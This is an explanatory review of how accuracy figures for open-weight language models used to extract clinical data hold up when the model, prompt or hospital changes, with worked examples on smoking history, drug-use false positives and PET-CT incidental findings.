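# Whether Validation Results for One Open-Weight Language Model Transfer to Other Models, Architectures and Sites

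## What is validated, and what changes when the model or the site changes

Information extraction turns free text into structured data by filling in a fixed set of fields from each document. It is useful in hospitals because much of what clinicians know about a patient is in typed or dictated notes, scan reports and letters, while a cancer registry or research database needs the same facts as columns in a table. Traditionally, people have copied the data by hand, which is slow and prone to error. *Performance of large language models for extracting clinical data* (Shankar, Sundar and colleagues, 2026) cites studies that found error rates of 5 to 20 percent even among experienced staff.

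Researchers have recently begun to hand this work to large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text and respond to text with text. A typical project picks a model, writes a prompt (the instructions that go in with every document), adjusts the wording until the output looks right, and adds some automatic checks. It then validates the setup by measuring accuracy on a few hundred documents that people have already labelled. When the team later wants to switch to a newer model, or a second hospital wants to borrow the prompt, nobody knows whether the accuracy figure still holds. Experience with older methods gives some reason for doubt. *End-to-End Pipeline Integrating Local Small Language Models and Machine Learning* recounts that systems of hand-written rules and classical machine learning often failed to carry over between institutions, or even between departments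 of one hospital, because documentation practices differed.

### Why open-weight models, and why medicine

An open-weight model is a language model whose parameters, the numbers set during training, are available for anyone to download and run on their own computers. A proprietary model is available only through its owner's service. *Cardiology knowledge assessment of retrieval-augmented open versus proprietary large language models* also distinguishes open-weight from open-source models, because developers of open-weight models typically withhold the training data and training code. A hospital that runs an open-weight model may therefore be unable to check whether the training text resembled the hospital's own notes.

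Privacy is the first attraction of open-weight models. *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (Spaanderman, Prathaban and colleagues, 2025) notes that most earlier studies relied on commercial cloud models, which is hard to reconcile with the need to keep patient records under local control. PhysioNet distributes MIMIC, a family of hospital datasets, under a signed agreement. Its *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025) states that this agreement explicitly forbids passing the records to third parties, including through an API. The document also strongly recommends local models.

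The other attraction is that downloaded weights do not change. Owners of proprietary models routinely update them without keeping the old version available, so the same prompt can give measurably different output a few weeks later. *Large Language Model–Based Agents for Physical Activity and Cognitive Training* describes this problem as model drift. A validation of such a model can therefore expire even if the hospital changes nothing. However, local models need substantial computing equipment, and in *Reducing Annotation Costs Using Knowledge Distillation for Label‑Efficient Negation Detection*, a study of radiology reports, the open-weight models did worse than the proprietary GPT-5.3 Chat.

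Nearly all the tests come from medicine, although an insurer or a law firm could ask the same question about moving a validated prompt. This is probably because medical text is sensitive enough to push people towards local models, many institutions write about the same diseases in their own ways, and clinicians already label records by hand for registries and trials, which provides correct answers to score against.

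### One note, from text to stored field

Consider an invented clinic note:

> Type 2 diabetes follow-up. Feels well, denies chest pain. Metformin 500 mg twice daily. BP 142/88. Mother had a stroke at 70. Foot sensation: normal / reduced / not tested. See again in 3 months.

The foot line is template text that the clinic's software puts into every note. The clinician should delete the options that do not apply but forgot to this time.

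The clinic prompts the model for eight fields: diagnosis, drug, dose, frequency, blood pressure, the patient's own history of stroke, foot sensation, and time to the next visit. It tells the model to include only facts about the patient, leave a field blank if the note doesn't give the information, and answer in JSON, a plain-text format of field names and values. The model returns the first five fields correctly. It also returns "yes" for stroke and "normal" for foot sensation, and it leaves the next visit blank.

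A script now checks that the output is valid JSON with all eight fields. The output then goes through a filter, meaning any automatic check that rejects, corrects or flags extracted values. This clinic's team knows about the foot template, so its filter blanks the foot field whenever all three options appear in the note. The database ends up with six values.

A human reader would also find six values in the note, but not the same six. The stored "yes" for stroke is an unsupported value, one that the note neither contains nor implies, since the stroke was the mother's. The missing "3 months" is an omission, a value that is in the document but not in the output. *Edge-Hosted LLM-Assisted NICU Discharge Summary Generation*, which scored written summaries rather than extracted fields, adds a third kind of error, contradiction, where the source and the output give conflicting values. A dose of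 850 mg would be an example here. *A review for navigating the trade-offs* (Sugihara, Milosavljevic and colleagues, 2026) lists negation ("denies chest pain"), facts attached to the wrong person or thing, and variant wordings such as "heart attack" for "myocardial infarction" among the persistent difficulties of extraction. A hazard is a feature of a document, such as the unedited foot line, that tends to cause a particular kind of error.

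### Scoring the result

Precision is the share of extracted values that are right, and recall is the share of true values that the system found. Five of the six values in the stored record are right, and the note contains six true values, so precision and recall are both 5/6, or 83 percent. The F1 score is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is also 83 percent. Before filtering, the system had extracted seven values, which gives a precision of 71 percent and an F1 of 77 percent. The filter raised F1 by six points, but that gain depended on the exact wording of one clinic's template.

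Other ways of counting give different scores for the same record. If a correctly empty foot field counts, six of the eight fields are correct, or 75 percent. Exact match gives credit only when every field in a document is right, so the score is zero. Shankar and colleagues report best accuracies between 87.7 and 97.4 percent in the studies they reviewed, but warn against comparing them because one study asked a single yes-or-no question of each report and another tried to fill 229 fields.

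Reported accuracy also depends on how unusable outputs are counted. Coverage is the share of records for which the model gives a usable, matchable output. Suppose a model produces valid JSON for 950 notes out of 1,000 and gets 90 percent of those right. Its accuracy is 90 percent if the failures are excluded and 85.5 percent if they count as errors. *Practical Guide to Large Language Models for Information Extraction* (Saha and Edgcomb, 2026) recommends that teams set that rule in advance and apply it consistently. Its demonstration excluded malformed outputs, which is reasonable for studying a model's judgement but overstates the model's performance for a clinic that needs an answer for every patient.

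An error profile records how often each kind of error occurs. Two models can make the same number of errors but have different profiles. On the diabetes note, one might invent a stroke and a foot examination while the other misses the dose and the next visit, and only the first would seriously harm a registry of stroke patients. *MedError* (Liu, Fu et al., 2025) shows how much the profile depends on the question. It sorts 1,187 errors from 4,237 notes at three hospitals into 25 classes; 707 were false positives and 480 were false negatives. When the task was to find patients who need help moving from bed to chair, the systems mostly missed cases, because clinicians describe that need in so many indirect ways. When the task was to find falls, false positives came in many more varieties, largely because "fall" has other meanings. The most frequent classes also differed between rule-based and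 neural systems. All four systems tested were older than the models hospitals now download, so the proportions may not hold for newer models. *MedError* also cites earlier work in which F1 fell by 4 to 72 percent when systems moved between institutions. That range is too wide to be much use for predicting the drop at a new site, which is a good reason to measure it there.

### How the models differ

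The studies of transfer cover three architectures, or basic designs. The oldest is the recurrent network, which processes a text one word at a time and keeps a running summary, so details from the start of a long note can fade. The other two are transformers, in which the representation of each word draws directly on other words in the passage.

Encoders such as BERT process the whole passage at once, using the words on either side of each word. They learn to predict words hidden during training. For extraction, researchers usually add a final layer that tags each word, for instance as the beginning of a drug name. Decoders such as Llama learn to predict the next word from the ones before it. Because they produce their answer as new text, they can return broken JSON or a drug that appears nowhere in the note. An encoder that tags words cannot add a drug that isn't in the note, but it can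 mark the mother's stroke as the patient's.

*A Study of Large Language Models for Patient Information Extraction* (Peng, Dong and colleagues, 2025) compared encoders and decoders on five sets of clinical text. The best decoder and the best encoder were almost equal at finding concepts such as drugs and symptoms, with average F1 scores of 0.898 and 0.895. The gap was wider for relations between concepts, such as which dose belongs to which drug, where the best decoder scored 0.898 and the best encoder 0.866. In a small sample of errors, the encoders could not handle overlapping or broken-up phrases, while the decoders largely could but sometimes gave the same item twice. Decoders do not always do better, however. In *Domain-specific versus general large language models*, an encoder adapted to medical text clearly beat Llama-based models at finding clinical entities, though its F1 was only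 0.43, and the larger models took 23 to 95 times as long.

Within one architecture, model size affects performance. Shankar and colleagues tabulate a comparison in which three sizes of Llama 3.1 extracted the same 51 features from the same breast pathology reports. The 405-billion-parameter version agreed with the reference on 94.7 percent of values, the 70-billion version on 91.6 percent and the 8-billion version on 75.0 percent.

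A difference in training data does not always change results much. Peng and colleagues compared the original 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 with a copy trained further on over 100 billion words of clinical text from the University of Florida's hospitals. After both received the same task training, the clinical copy scored 0.002 higher on average, 0.001 higher on notes from Florida, and slightly lower on one of the other sets.

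That task training is fine-tuning, which means training a model further on labelled examples of the task, and its effect can be large. In *Human level information extraction from clinical reports with finetuned language models*, a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama got every field right in 90.0 percent of reports on average, while two other open models without fine-tuning did so in 56.8 and 39.1 percent. But a fine-tuned model's performance depends on the examples it was trained on. Peng and colleagues trained their best model on three datasets and tested it on a fourth. Its F1 for concepts averaged 0.36, compared with about 0.90 after training on a dataset's own examples. Adding twenty labelled examples from the new dataset raised it to 0.78. The datasets differed in their label definitions as well as their sources, so a change of hospital explains only some unknown part of the drop.

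### The configuration, and six ways to change it

The score for the diabetes note came from a particular model, prompt, list of fields and filter, used together on one clinic's writing. Changing the filter lowers F1 from 83 to 77 percent with the same model. A team therefore validates a whole configuration, which includes the model, prompt, fields, filters and software settings. Saha and Edgcomb ask teams to record the model version, any quantization (storing the parameters with fewer digits to save memory), the hardware, the settings that control randomness and output length, whether documents are processed singly or in batches, and how the system handles errors. *Designing reproducible large-language-model-assisted scientific analyses* likewise cautions that having the weights is not enough for an exact rerun.

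A validation result also depends on the site, meaning a hospital, clinic or network with its own record system and writing habits. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) argues that even a successful test at an outside hospital describes only one place, period and group of patients. The paper is about models that predict a patient's risk, not about extraction, but one of its examples is relevant here. A neural network for detecting hip fractures on X-rays scored 0.78 on a scale where 1 is perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance. When researchers compared fractures with non-fractures matched for patient traits and for factors such as scanner model and order priority, the score fell to 0.52. Much of the apparent skill had come from how the hospitals worked. Text offers similar shortcuts. *Large Language Models for Accurate Medical Chart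 Abstraction* (2026), which extracted data from stroke procedure reports within a single health system, acknowledges that other institutions' templates, documentation styles and terms could affect the model's performance.

Studies that test whether a result carries over make one or more of these moves:

- A new site. The configuration stays as it was and the notes come from somewhere else, with other templates, abbreviations, section order and patients. If the original site played no part in supplying the new notes, and the new site played none in development, this is external validation, which only one of the nine studies that Shankar and colleagues reviewed had carried out.
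- A new model. The prompt, fields and filters stay, and a different set of weights does the work.
- A new version, the next release from the same developer, often under almost the same name.
- A new prompt, which may mean a reworded instruction, an added example or an extra field.
- New software or settings around the same weights.
- Several of these at once.

Studies often change several things at once, which makes their results hard to interpret. Saha and Edgcomb refined their prompts with Llama 3.2 on notes that GPT-4o had written, then ran the final test with the much larger Llama 3.3 on notes from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Changing the notes guards against a prompt that suits only one style of note, but because the model changed too, a change in score could come from either. Spaanderman and colleagues ran their Dutch and English reports on one serving program and their Czech reports on another,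 so country, language, disease and software all changed together.

### The same model where the finding is rarer

One effect of a new site needs no change in the model's behaviour at all. Take a yes-or-no field, such as whether the patient has had a stroke, and a model with a recall of 90 percent. Its specificity, the share of notes without the finding that it correctly leaves unflagged, is 95 percent. Precision then depends on prevalence, the share of notes that really have the finding. *Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores* gives the formula:

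precision = (recall × prevalence) ÷ [recall × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

With 10,000 notes at each of two sites, the counts are as follows.

| | Finding in 30% of notes | Finding in 3% of notes |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with the finding | 3,000 | 300 |
| Correctly flagged | 2,700 | 270 |
| Notes without the finding | 7,000 | 9,700 |
| Wrongly flagged | 350 | 485 |
| Precision | 89% | 36% |
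| F1 | 0.89 | 0.51 |
| Overall accuracy | 93.5% | 94.9% |

Nearly nine in ten flags are right at the first site, but almost two in three are wrong at the second. Overall accuracy is still slightly higher at the second site because it is determined mostly by the many easy negatives.

Precision can fall sharply when a tool moves from a balanced validation sample to a site where the condition is rare. Klontzas, Groot Lipman and colleagues (2025), in *ESR Essentials*, give the example of a cleared product that detects blood clots in the lung on scans with 94 percent recall and 95 percent specificity. Its precision is 37 percent where 3 percent of patients have a clot. They report that studies for regulatory approval commonly use samples in which about half the patients have the disease, and at that prevalence the product's precision would be 95 percent. Text-extraction studies also use balanced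 samples. Saha and Edgcomb's development set for detecting self-harm held 50 positive and 50 negative notes, and their prompt found all the positives with five false alarms, a precision of 91 percent. At a prevalence of 3 percent, the same recall and specificity would give a precision of 24 percent.

Prevalence often differs less than tenfold between real sites, but smaller differences still affect precision. In a study of ovarian tumours that Van Calster and colleagues describe, 26 percent of patients at specialist cancer centres had a malignant tumour, compared with 10 percent elsewhere. At those rates, the invented model above would have a precision of 86 percent at the specialist centres and 67 percent elsewhere.

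This all assumes that recall and specificity stay the same. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* treats them as stable for practical purposes, but allows that they can shift with the population. The assumption is less safe for extraction from text, because documentation style directly affects both. For example, a template that prints the word "stroke" in every note can produce false alarms however rare strokes are. The formula helps separate the effect of prevalence from the effect of changes in recall or specificity. If measured precision at the second site is 36 percent, prevalence accounts for the whole fall. If it is 22 percent and recall is unchanged, specificity has dropped to about 90 percent, and someone has to read the wrongly flagged notes to find out why.

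## Smoking history in two record systems, with equal accuracy and different errors

In one of the few direct tests of how local writing affects extraction errors, researchers ran the same smoking history extraction on notes from two very different record systems and traced the errors to features of the notes.

*Lung cancer screening completion rates and neighborhood disadvantage among primary care patients* sets out the US eligibility rule for lung cancer screening. It covers people aged 50 to 80 who have at least 20 pack-years (packs per day multiplied by years of smoking) and either smoke now or quit within the past 15 years. A hypothetical 62-year-old who smoked a pack and a half a day for 14 years and quit ten years ago has 21 pack-years and qualifies. If the model returns one pack a day, the total drops to 14 and the patient appears ineligible. The structured part of the record is often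 too incomplete to help. The screening study could not determine how many of its own patients were eligible because so much of the smoking data was missing.

### Two sets of notes with almost the same score

*Hazard-aware adaptations bridge the generalization gap in large language models*, a 2025 preprint, pairs a public dataset with a private one to address the concern that most machine-learning studies in health care show success on the same few public datasets. The private notes came from more than 100 sites of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which provides health care to former members of the armed forces. The public notes came from MIMIC-III, which holds records of more than 60,000 critical-care patients at a single Boston hospital, according to *Extraction of Substance Use Information From Clinical Notes*. Those records date from 2001 to 2012, according to *The Foundational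 Capabilities of Large Language Models in Predicting Postoperative Risks* (2024). The two sources therefore differ in patients and type of care as well as in writing habits.

The researchers tested the model on five smoking-history tasks of varying difficulty. They compared zero-shot prompts, which give instructions but no worked examples, with adapted prompts written to address errors they had seen. The adapted prompts transferred better between the two institutions, with a macro-F1 of 0.86 on the VA notes and 0.85 on MIMIC-III. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of F1 scores across categories, so a rare category counts as much as a common one.

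The researchers also analysed 2,955 notes and outputs and sorted the errors by hazard. The distribution of hazards differed significantly between the institutions, though a hospital that saw only the two accuracy figures might conclude that nothing important had changed.

The abstract mentions an "untrained institution", which implies that the team fitted the prompts to errors at one of the two institutions, but it does not say which one. It also refers to the model only as an LLM, without saying whether it was open-weight. The model's identity matters because performance on VA notes can vary widely between models. In *Using Open-Source Large Language Models to Identify Access to Germline Genetic Testing*, another VA team ran three open-weight models locally on notes to determine whether veterans with breast cancer had access to genetic testing. Llama 3 70B scored an F1 of 0.912, Llama 3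 8B 0.811, and the older Llama 2 70B 0.644. A hospital therefore cannot assume that the near-tie in the smoking study would hold for whichever model it downloads.

Similar overall accuracy on two sets of notes can also hide low accuracy on one field. In *Longitudinal symptom severity tracking in vagus nerve stimulation patients*, the source of the notes had little effect on overall accuracy, but the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B found every case of suicidal thoughts in notes on patients with nerve-stimulating implants and only 80 percent of cases in notes from another source. Every other model in that study also did worse on the second source.

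### Two causes that need different fixes

The smoking study separates two reasons why one institution may have more errors of a given kind. The first is that the hazard is more common there. Template text was the clearest case. It appeared more often in the VA notes (adjusted p = 0.004) and led to more errors of that type there. The second is that the model handles the same hazard worse at one institution. This happened where the task's rules conflicted with patterns the model had learned in its original training. Although this hazard was about equally common at both institutions, the resulting errors were more frequent at the one the team had not used for adaptation (adjusted p = 0.007).

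The relation behind this is simple:

expected errors of one kind = number of notes × share of notes with the hazard × error rate when the hazard is present

Template text changed the second factor. The conflict between rules and habits changed the third.

Suppose, for example, that a registry counts anyone who quit within the past year as a current smoker. In ordinary English that person is a former smoker, and a model trained on ordinary English will tend to classify them that way. A team can add the registry's rule to the prompt, test it on notes that read "quit 3 months ago", and see the errors disappear. But if another hospital's notes read "tobacco-free since Easter", the model may still classify the patient as a former smoker.

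Now put both hazards into two invented sites with 1,000 notes each.

| | Site A | Site B |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with unedited template text | 400 | 100 |
| Error rate on those notes | 20% | 20% |
| Template errors | 80 | 20 |
| Notes about recent quitters | 100 | 100 |
| Error rate on those notes | 20% | 80% |
| Recent-quitter errors | 20 | 80 |
| Total errors | 100 | 100 |

Both sites have the same number of errors but need different fixes. A script that removes the template before the model reads the note could prevent up to 80 errors at site A but at most 20 at site B. Site B's team would do better to rewrite the rule on quitting and add examples in the site's own wording, which would prevent 60 errors if it brought the error rate down to site A's 20 percent.

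To fill in such a table, someone has to count the notes containing the hazard that the model got right, as well as those it got wrong. The model handles templates equally well at both sites, but site A has four times as many template errors as site B, so anyone who read only the errors might think the model did worse on site A's templates.

Both factors can also move at once, in opposite directions. Write h for the share of notes with the hazard and e for the error rate when it is present. The difference in errors per note between the sites then splits exactly into two parts:

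h_A × e_A − h_B × e_B = (h_A − h_B) × (average of e_A and e_B) + (e_A − e_B) × (average of h_A and h_B)

Suppose the model's error rate on template notes at site B were 30 percent instead of 20. Site A would still have more template errors, 80 compared with 30. The template's wider use at site A would add 75 errors to the gap, and the model's lower error rate there would subtract 25, leaving a difference of 50. Site B would look safer for this model only because few of its clinicians use the template yet. If they adopted it as widely as site A has, template errors there would rise from 30 to 120.

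The two adjusted p-values in the smoking study, 0.004 and 0.007, are evidence that these effects are real, but they do not measure how many extra errors each hazard caused. The adjustment accounts for the number of comparisons, since testing many hazards will produce some differences by chance. A finding of "similar" prevalence is also weaker than a finding of equal prevalence, because a study can miss a modest difference.

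The researchers also used their adapted system to identify veterans eligible for screening. Among veterans who later developed lung cancer, it identified 59 percent as eligible, compared with 8 percent for the VA's current national tools. This large improvement shows how much smoking history is in free text. But because the figure covers only people who later had cancer, it doesn't measure how many veterans the system would wrongly mark as eligible, an error that template text could easily cause.

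### Drinking, smoking and false reports of drug use

Ordinary sentences can also mislead a model, and they are harder to spot than a template. In *Spurious Correlations and Beyond*, Sakib, Zhu and colleagues (2025) asked whether a note's account of drinking or smoking could lead a model to report drug use that the note does not support.

The researchers used the social-history sections of notes, which cover topics such as living situation, work, smoking, alcohol and drugs. The sections came from the MIMIC-III portion of SHAC, a labelled collection. The model first found the words about drug use and then classified the use as current, past, or none/unknown. The researchers measured the false positive rate (1 minus specificity), which is the share of notes without recorded drug use that the model classified as "current" or "past".

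The models were all open-weight and included two sizes of Llama 3.1, Med42 (a medical version of Llama 3), and Qwen-72B. The table gives rounded false positive rates according to whether the note recorded past or current drinking or smoking.

| Model and method | Drinking | No drinking | Smoking | No smoking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, instructions only | 66% | 29% | 61% | 30% |
| Llama 70B, three examples | 48% | 12% | 36% | 18% |
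| Llama 8B, before fine-tuning | 73% | 37% | 74% | 34% |
| Llama 8B, fine-tuned | 32% | 12% | 36% | 7% |
| Med42 70B, three examples | 67% | 16% | 57% | 20% |
| Qwen-72B, three examples | 63% | 47% | 53% | 53% |

In the Llama family, a record of drinking or smoking roughly doubled the rate of false reports or raised it even more. Despite its medical training, Med42 made more false reports than the general Llama 70B with the same number of examples. Qwen, by contrast, made many false reports in all groups, with somewhat more when the patient drank and just as many whether or not the patient smoked.

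These comparisons do not prove that the words themselves caused the errors, because patients who drink may have longer or messier social histories, and a note in the "no drinking" column can still contain the word "alcohol", as in "denies alcohol". So Sakib and colleagues deleted the mentions of alcohol and ran the models again. In notes that recorded drinking, the false-report rate for Llama 70B without examples fell from 66 to 55 percent, or from 96 to 80 false reports if there were 145 such notes, a total that fits the published percentages. The words are part of the cause, but deleting them closed less than a third of the 37-point gap between notes with and without drinking. Something else in those notes, perhaps the remaining mentions of smoking, must explain the rest.

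The researchers tried several remedies. For Llama 70B on notes that recorded drinking, three worked examples cut the rate from 66 to 48 percent, and using up to eight cut it only to 46. A warning never to assume that one behaviour implies another lowered it to 41 percent. Adding an instruction to reason step by step to the examples lowered it to 34 percent.

The same remedies had very different effects on the other models. The warning cut Qwen's rate from 63 to 34 percent but Med42's only from 67 to 63. Step-by-step reasoning was the best prompt for all three large models, but Qwen, which benefited most, still gave false reports for 29 percent of these notes. The paper does not report whether the more cautious prompts missed more real cases. A low false positive rate does not rule this out, since a model that always answered "none" would have a rate of zero and miss every drug user.

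Fine-tuning cut the rate for Llama 8B from 73 to 32 percent. However, the training examples and the test notes both came from the MIMIC-III part of the collection, so some of the gain may be due to the model's familiarity with one hospital's phrasing.

The patient's sex may matter too. On notes that recorded drinking, Llama 70B without examples made false reports for 71 percent of men and 54 percent of women, while Qwen did so for 61 percent of men and 68 percent of women. The percentages imply only 41 women in this group, and men's notes may differ from women's in other ways, so sex itself may not explain these differences. If it does, the same configuration would have a different error rate at a hospital with mostly male patients.

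The study used a single source of notes, so it did not test a move between sites, but it does show how errors could depend on local writing habits. Suppose one clinic records drinking only when it is a problem, and 20 percent of its notes without drug use mention current or past drinking. Another clinic asks everyone and records even occasional drinking, so its share is 60 percent. At the error rates of Llama 70B without examples, the model would falsely report drug use in about 36 percent of the notes without drug use at the first clinic and about 51 percent at the second, even if the patients had identical habits.

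The usefulness of a filter based on smoking history would also depend on the model. Suppose a hospital sent drug-use answers for human review whenever the note recorded smoking. The published rates fit 162 notes with smoking and 205 without, so reviewers would check 44 percent of the notes. They would see 99 of the 160 false reports (62 percent) from Llama 70B prompted without examples. With Qwen, they would see 86 of 195 (44 percent), no better than if they checked the same number of notes at random.

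## Scan reports from two London hospitals with different report layouts

A model fine-tuned on scan reports from one London hospital did clearly worse at another, whereas the smoking-history prompts scored almost the same at two very different institutions.

Barlow, Chicklore and colleagues (2025), in *Open LLM-based actionable incidental finding extraction from [18F]fluorodeoxyglucose PET-CT radiology reports*, trained the model to identify actionable incidental findings in reports of lung cancer scans. A PET-CT scan shows the body's anatomy and where tissue takes up a radioactive sugar, as tumours tend to do. An incidental finding, such as a swollen aorta or an unrelated cancer, is separate from the reason for the scan, and it is actionable if someone needs to treat or monitor it. Emphysema is common in people with lung cancer, so the researchers counted it if the report called it "severe"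 but not if it was "mild" or "moderate".

The model reads a whole report, copies out every sentence about such a finding, and labels the report positive if there is at least one. The team trained it on 1,999 reports from the King's College London and Guy's and St Thomas' PET Centre (St Thomas'), used 248 more to choose the model and settings, and kept 250 for testing. It then tested the model on 460 reports from the Royal Free Hospital, which supplied no training reports.

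### Fine-tuning with 4-bit parameters

Putting worked examples in the prompt had not helped in early experiments, so the team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B. Updating all eight billion parameters would have needed more memory than its single consumer graphics card had. The team instead used a method from Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023), in *QLoRA*, which stores each original parameter in 4 bits. Four bits allow only 16 distinct values, so each small block of parameters also has its own scaling factor. These parameters stay frozen, and training changes only some small added matrices called adapters. For a layer with input X and original parameters W, the output becomes

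Y = XW + s × X L₁ L₂

where L₁ and L₂ are the two adapter matrices and s is a fixed number. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 16.8 million parameters. At the adapter width of 16 that Barlow's team chose, L₁ and L₂ together hold 131,072, which is less than 1 percent as many. Dettmers and colleagues cut the memory needed to fine-tune a 65-billion-parameter model from over 780 gigabytes to under 48 without losing accuracy. Barlow's team also saw no loss from 4-bit storage in its early tests.

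The adapters were fitted only to St Thomas' reports, so they may have learned that centre's layout and phrasing along with the task. The base model was also chosen using St Thomas' reports. On the 248 validation reports, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 0.816 across the two levels of scoring, and Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, averaged 0.815. Only Llama was tested on Royal Free reports, so nobody knows whether Phi-4 would have performed better there.

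### Scores at the two hospitals

The document-level score is the macro-F1 for labelling each report as positive or negative. The sentence-level score measures whether the model copied out the same sentences as the physicians who labelled the reports.

| | St Thomas' | Royal Free |
|---|---|---|
| Usual order of findings | By priority | By anatomy |
| Mean length | 406 tokens | 570 tokens |
| Relevant sentences per report | 0.9 | 1.7 |
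| Positive reports | 42% | 62% |
| Document-level F1 | 0.917 | 0.790 |
| Sentence-level precision | 0.787 | 0.588 |
| Sentence-level recall | 0.724 | 0.470 |
| Sentence-level F1 | 0.754 | 0.522 |

Tokens are the words and parts of words that a model processes. Reports ordered by priority list the most important findings first, while those ordered by anatomy list findings from the head down to the legs.

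The scores in the table are averages over three training runs with different random seeds. The paper's discussion gives slightly different figures, 0.925 and 0.812 for documents and 0.745 and 0.524 for sentences. The document figures match the only run with published full counts, so the discussion probably uses that run. The drop between hospitals is much larger than the variation between runs.

### Which errors increased

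The document-level drop appears to come from missed positive reports rather than extra false positives. Barlow and colleagues attribute it to false positives and worry about alert fatigue, in which staff stop paying attention because there are too many alerts. For the Royal Free, they report 218 and 157 correct labels and 68 and 17 errors, and describe the 68 as false positives. But the sample contained 286 positive reports and 174 negative ones, so the numbers add up only if the 68 are positive reports that the model missed (218 + 68 = 286) and the 17 are false alarms (157 + 17 = 174). The three-run averages, about 79 missed reports and 17 false alarms, also fit this reading.

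| | St Thomas' | Royal Free |
|---|---|---|
| Positive reports | 104 | 286 |
| Missed by the model | 11 (10.6%) | 68 (23.8%) |
| Negative reports | 146 | 174 |
| Wrongly flagged | 7 (4.8%) | 17 (9.8%) |
| Flagged reports that were truly positive | 93% | 93% |
| Unflagged reports that were truly negative | 93% | 70% |

The Royal Free sample had a larger share of positive reports, so some extra misses were expected. At St Thomas' error rates, the model would have missed about 30 of the 286 positive reports and wrongly flagged about 8 of the 174 negative ones. It would have made about 39 errors instead of 85, and document-level F1 would have been about 0.91 instead of 0.81. Most of the increase in errors therefore came from a higher error rate, as with the recent-quitter errors in the smoking example.

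The larger share of positive reports cannot explain the extra false alarms, because it leaves proportionally fewer negative reports to flag by mistake. But the increase could be due to chance, since there were only 24 false alarms across both hospitals and a simple comparison of the two rates gives p ≈ 0.09. The same comparison for missed reports gives p ≈ 0.004.

Precision was 93 percent at both hospitals, even though the false-alarm rate at the Royal Free was twice that at St Thomas', because a larger share of the Royal Free's reports were positive. With St Thomas' share of positive reports and the Royal Free's error rates, precision would have been 85 percent. A Royal Free team that checked only the flagged reports would therefore have seen no decline. But 30 percent of the unflagged reports there contained something that needed action, compared with 7 percent at St Thomas'. This happened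 even though positive reports at the Royal Free had about 2.7 relevant sentences on average, against 2.2 at St Thomas', which should have made it easier to catch at least one.

### Sentence scores and writing style

The team's scoring method makes the sentence-level drop harder to interpret. A sentence counted as correct only if it matched the physicians' version exactly after a script had stripped spaces, punctuation and numbers from both ends. *ACL-Verbatim* (2026) explains that exact matching counts any difference in where a passage starts or stops as both a false positive and a false negative. If a model finds all 100 relevant sentences at a hospital but leaves out a short heading at the start of 25 of them, its precision, recall and F1 all fall to 75 percent.

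Barlow and colleagues call an error "soft" if it is unlikely to affect care and "hard" if it is a genuine mistake. In one soft error, the model copied a sentence correctly but dropped the words "other findings" from the start. In another, it returned only one of a report's two mentions of the same kidney nodule. Stray characters in the text can also cause soft errors. Hard errors include missing a finding, returning something that isn't an incidental finding, and misjudging whether a finding needs action. For example, the model returned an enlarged prostate that the physicians had not considered actionable. The researchers noticed no invented sentences, though they did not formally check every output.

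The paper gives examples of soft and hard errors but no counts. Its published scores allow a rough limit on how many could be boundary errors. The Royal Free reports had about 780 relevant sentences. The model returned about 625, of which about 365 matched exactly. If all the others were correct sentences with different boundaries, true recall would be 80 percent instead of 47. At St Thomas', the same generous assumption raises recall from 72 to 92 percent. Boundary errors could explain the whole gap in recall between the hospitals only if they made up about three-quarters of the mismatched sentences at the Royal Free and none at St Thomas', which seems unlikely. The document-level score, which does not depend on sentence boundaries, also fell.

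Boundary errors can be more common in some styles of writing than in others. Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Linguistic Blind Spots in Clinical Decision Extraction*, used a fine-tuned encoder to find medical decisions in hospital discharge summaries. They sorted the decisions by their share of common words such as "the" and "if", which is low in terse notes and high in narrative prose. With exact matching, the model found 58 percent of the tersest decisions and 24 percent of the most narrative ones, a gap of 34 points. When an extracted passage only had to overlap substantially with the right one, the gap shrank to 12 points, and overall recall rose from 48 to 71 percent. About two-thirds of the original gap came from disagreement over where passages begin and end. Exact matching could therefore make the same model look much worse at a hospital whose clinicians write in full sentences than at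 one whose clinicians write in fragments.

More flexible scoring methods can be sensitive to style too. In *Reporting Practice Matters*, Jeong, Li and colleagues (2026) studied models that write chest X-ray reports. Researchers usually score these reports by comparing them with a radiologist's. The team had a language model rewrite the radiologists' reports in other styles while keeping the clinical meaning. Radiologists checked 480 of the rewrites and found a major discrepancy in only 1.2 percent. In one case, the rewrite condensed the radiologist's list of normal findings into a phrase, and the score of the model's unchanged report fell from 0.833 to 0. Condensing the normal findings across a whole test set moved one model from third place to first.

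One remedy is to publish both a strict score and a tolerant one. *Key Coverage Matters* (2026), a paper on extraction from scanned clinical reports, pairs exact matching with a version that allows small differences at the start or end of a value but not in the middle. If a drop between hospitals largely disappears under the tolerant score, the likely cause is errors in where the extracted values start or end.

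### Possible causes of the real drop

Barlow and colleagues suspect that the Royal Free's longer reports and different layout made the task harder. This is plausible, but the two sets of reports also differed in other ways, some described in the group's earlier study of nearly the same reports, Barlow, Chicklore and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware automatic TNM staging classification for [18F] Fluorodeoxyglucose PET-CT reports*. The team picked the St Thomas' reports by diagnosis code. The Royal Free data had no such codes, so the team searched for terms such as "primary lung". The two methods may have selected different kinds of patients.

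The labelling also differed between the hospitals. One physician labelled the St Thomas' reports, while that physician and a colleague both labelled the Royal Free reports and then settled their disagreements. Two readers may notice more findings than one, which would increase both the number of sentences labelled relevant and the number the model appears to miss. The two labellers' initial agreement on incidental findings was 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, so some labels were matters of judgement.

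The study includes only one hospital for each report layout, so it cannot separate the effects of layout, report length, patients, selection and labelling. Layout and length may also be linked, since a report organised to cover the whole body is likely to be longer and to mention more incidental findings.

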